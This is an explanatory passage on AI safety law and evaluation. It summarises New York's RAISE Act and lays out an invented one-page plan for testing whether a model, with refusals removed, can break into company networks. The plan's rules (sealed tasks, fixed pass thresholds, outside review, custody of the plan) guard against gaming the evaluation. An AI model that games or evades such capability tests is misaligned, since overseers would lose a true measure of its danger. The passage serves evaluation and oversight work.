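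**New York's RAISE Act.** Governor Kathy Hochul signed this law in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California allows 15 days, and sets a higher maximum penalty of $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it. The original bill would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban. A developer in New York will therefore have to follow its own thresholds, however high it sets them.

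### A one-page evaluation plan

None of these laws requires a plan for each model, but Larch could write a one-page plan for its network test. All the details below are invented, and the pass rule comes from the earlier sixty-task example.

| Entry | What Larch writes |
|---|---|
| Model | The finished model and its last two snapshots, all with refusals removed |
| Feared harm | Criminals use the model to break into company networks without expert help |
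| Capability threshold | Breaking into 20 per cent of ordinary company networks |
| Assumptions | The test networks are no harder than real ones, and attackers have no better methods than the testers |
| Forecast | The model will break into about 8 per cent |
| Test | 60 unseen networks, with ten attempts at each and eight hours per attempt |
| Elicitation | Two engineers spend three weeks improving prompts and tools on practice networks, and the outside evaluator checks their work |
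| Scoring | A network counts if any attempt reaches the target file, even by an unintended route or after setting off an alarm |
| Faults | Larch repeats a faulty run on a spare network, whether the run succeeded or failed, and excludes nothing else |
| Pass rule | Each of the three versions breaks into six networks or fewer |
| Unclear result | If faults leave more than three networks untested, there is no verdict and Larch may not release the model |
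| Consequence of failing | Larch holds the model back until the evaluator confirms that filters stop at least 99 per cent of attack requests in a separate sealed test |
| Late evidence | It can stop a release but cannot clear a model that has failed |
| Scope and expiry | Clearance ends after six months, or as soon as the model gets new tools, wider permissions or more running time |
| Custody | Larch publishes one numbered fingerprint before training ends, and the evaluator holds the full plan and the tasks |
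| Review | The evaluator has two weeks with the results before release and may publish any disagreement |
| Changes | Stricter rules apply at once and looser ones only from the next model, and Larch publishes the old and new wording, its evidence, the scores it had seen and the verdict under both versions |
| Publication | Larch releases everything except the tasks on the day it announces its decision, whatever the verdict |
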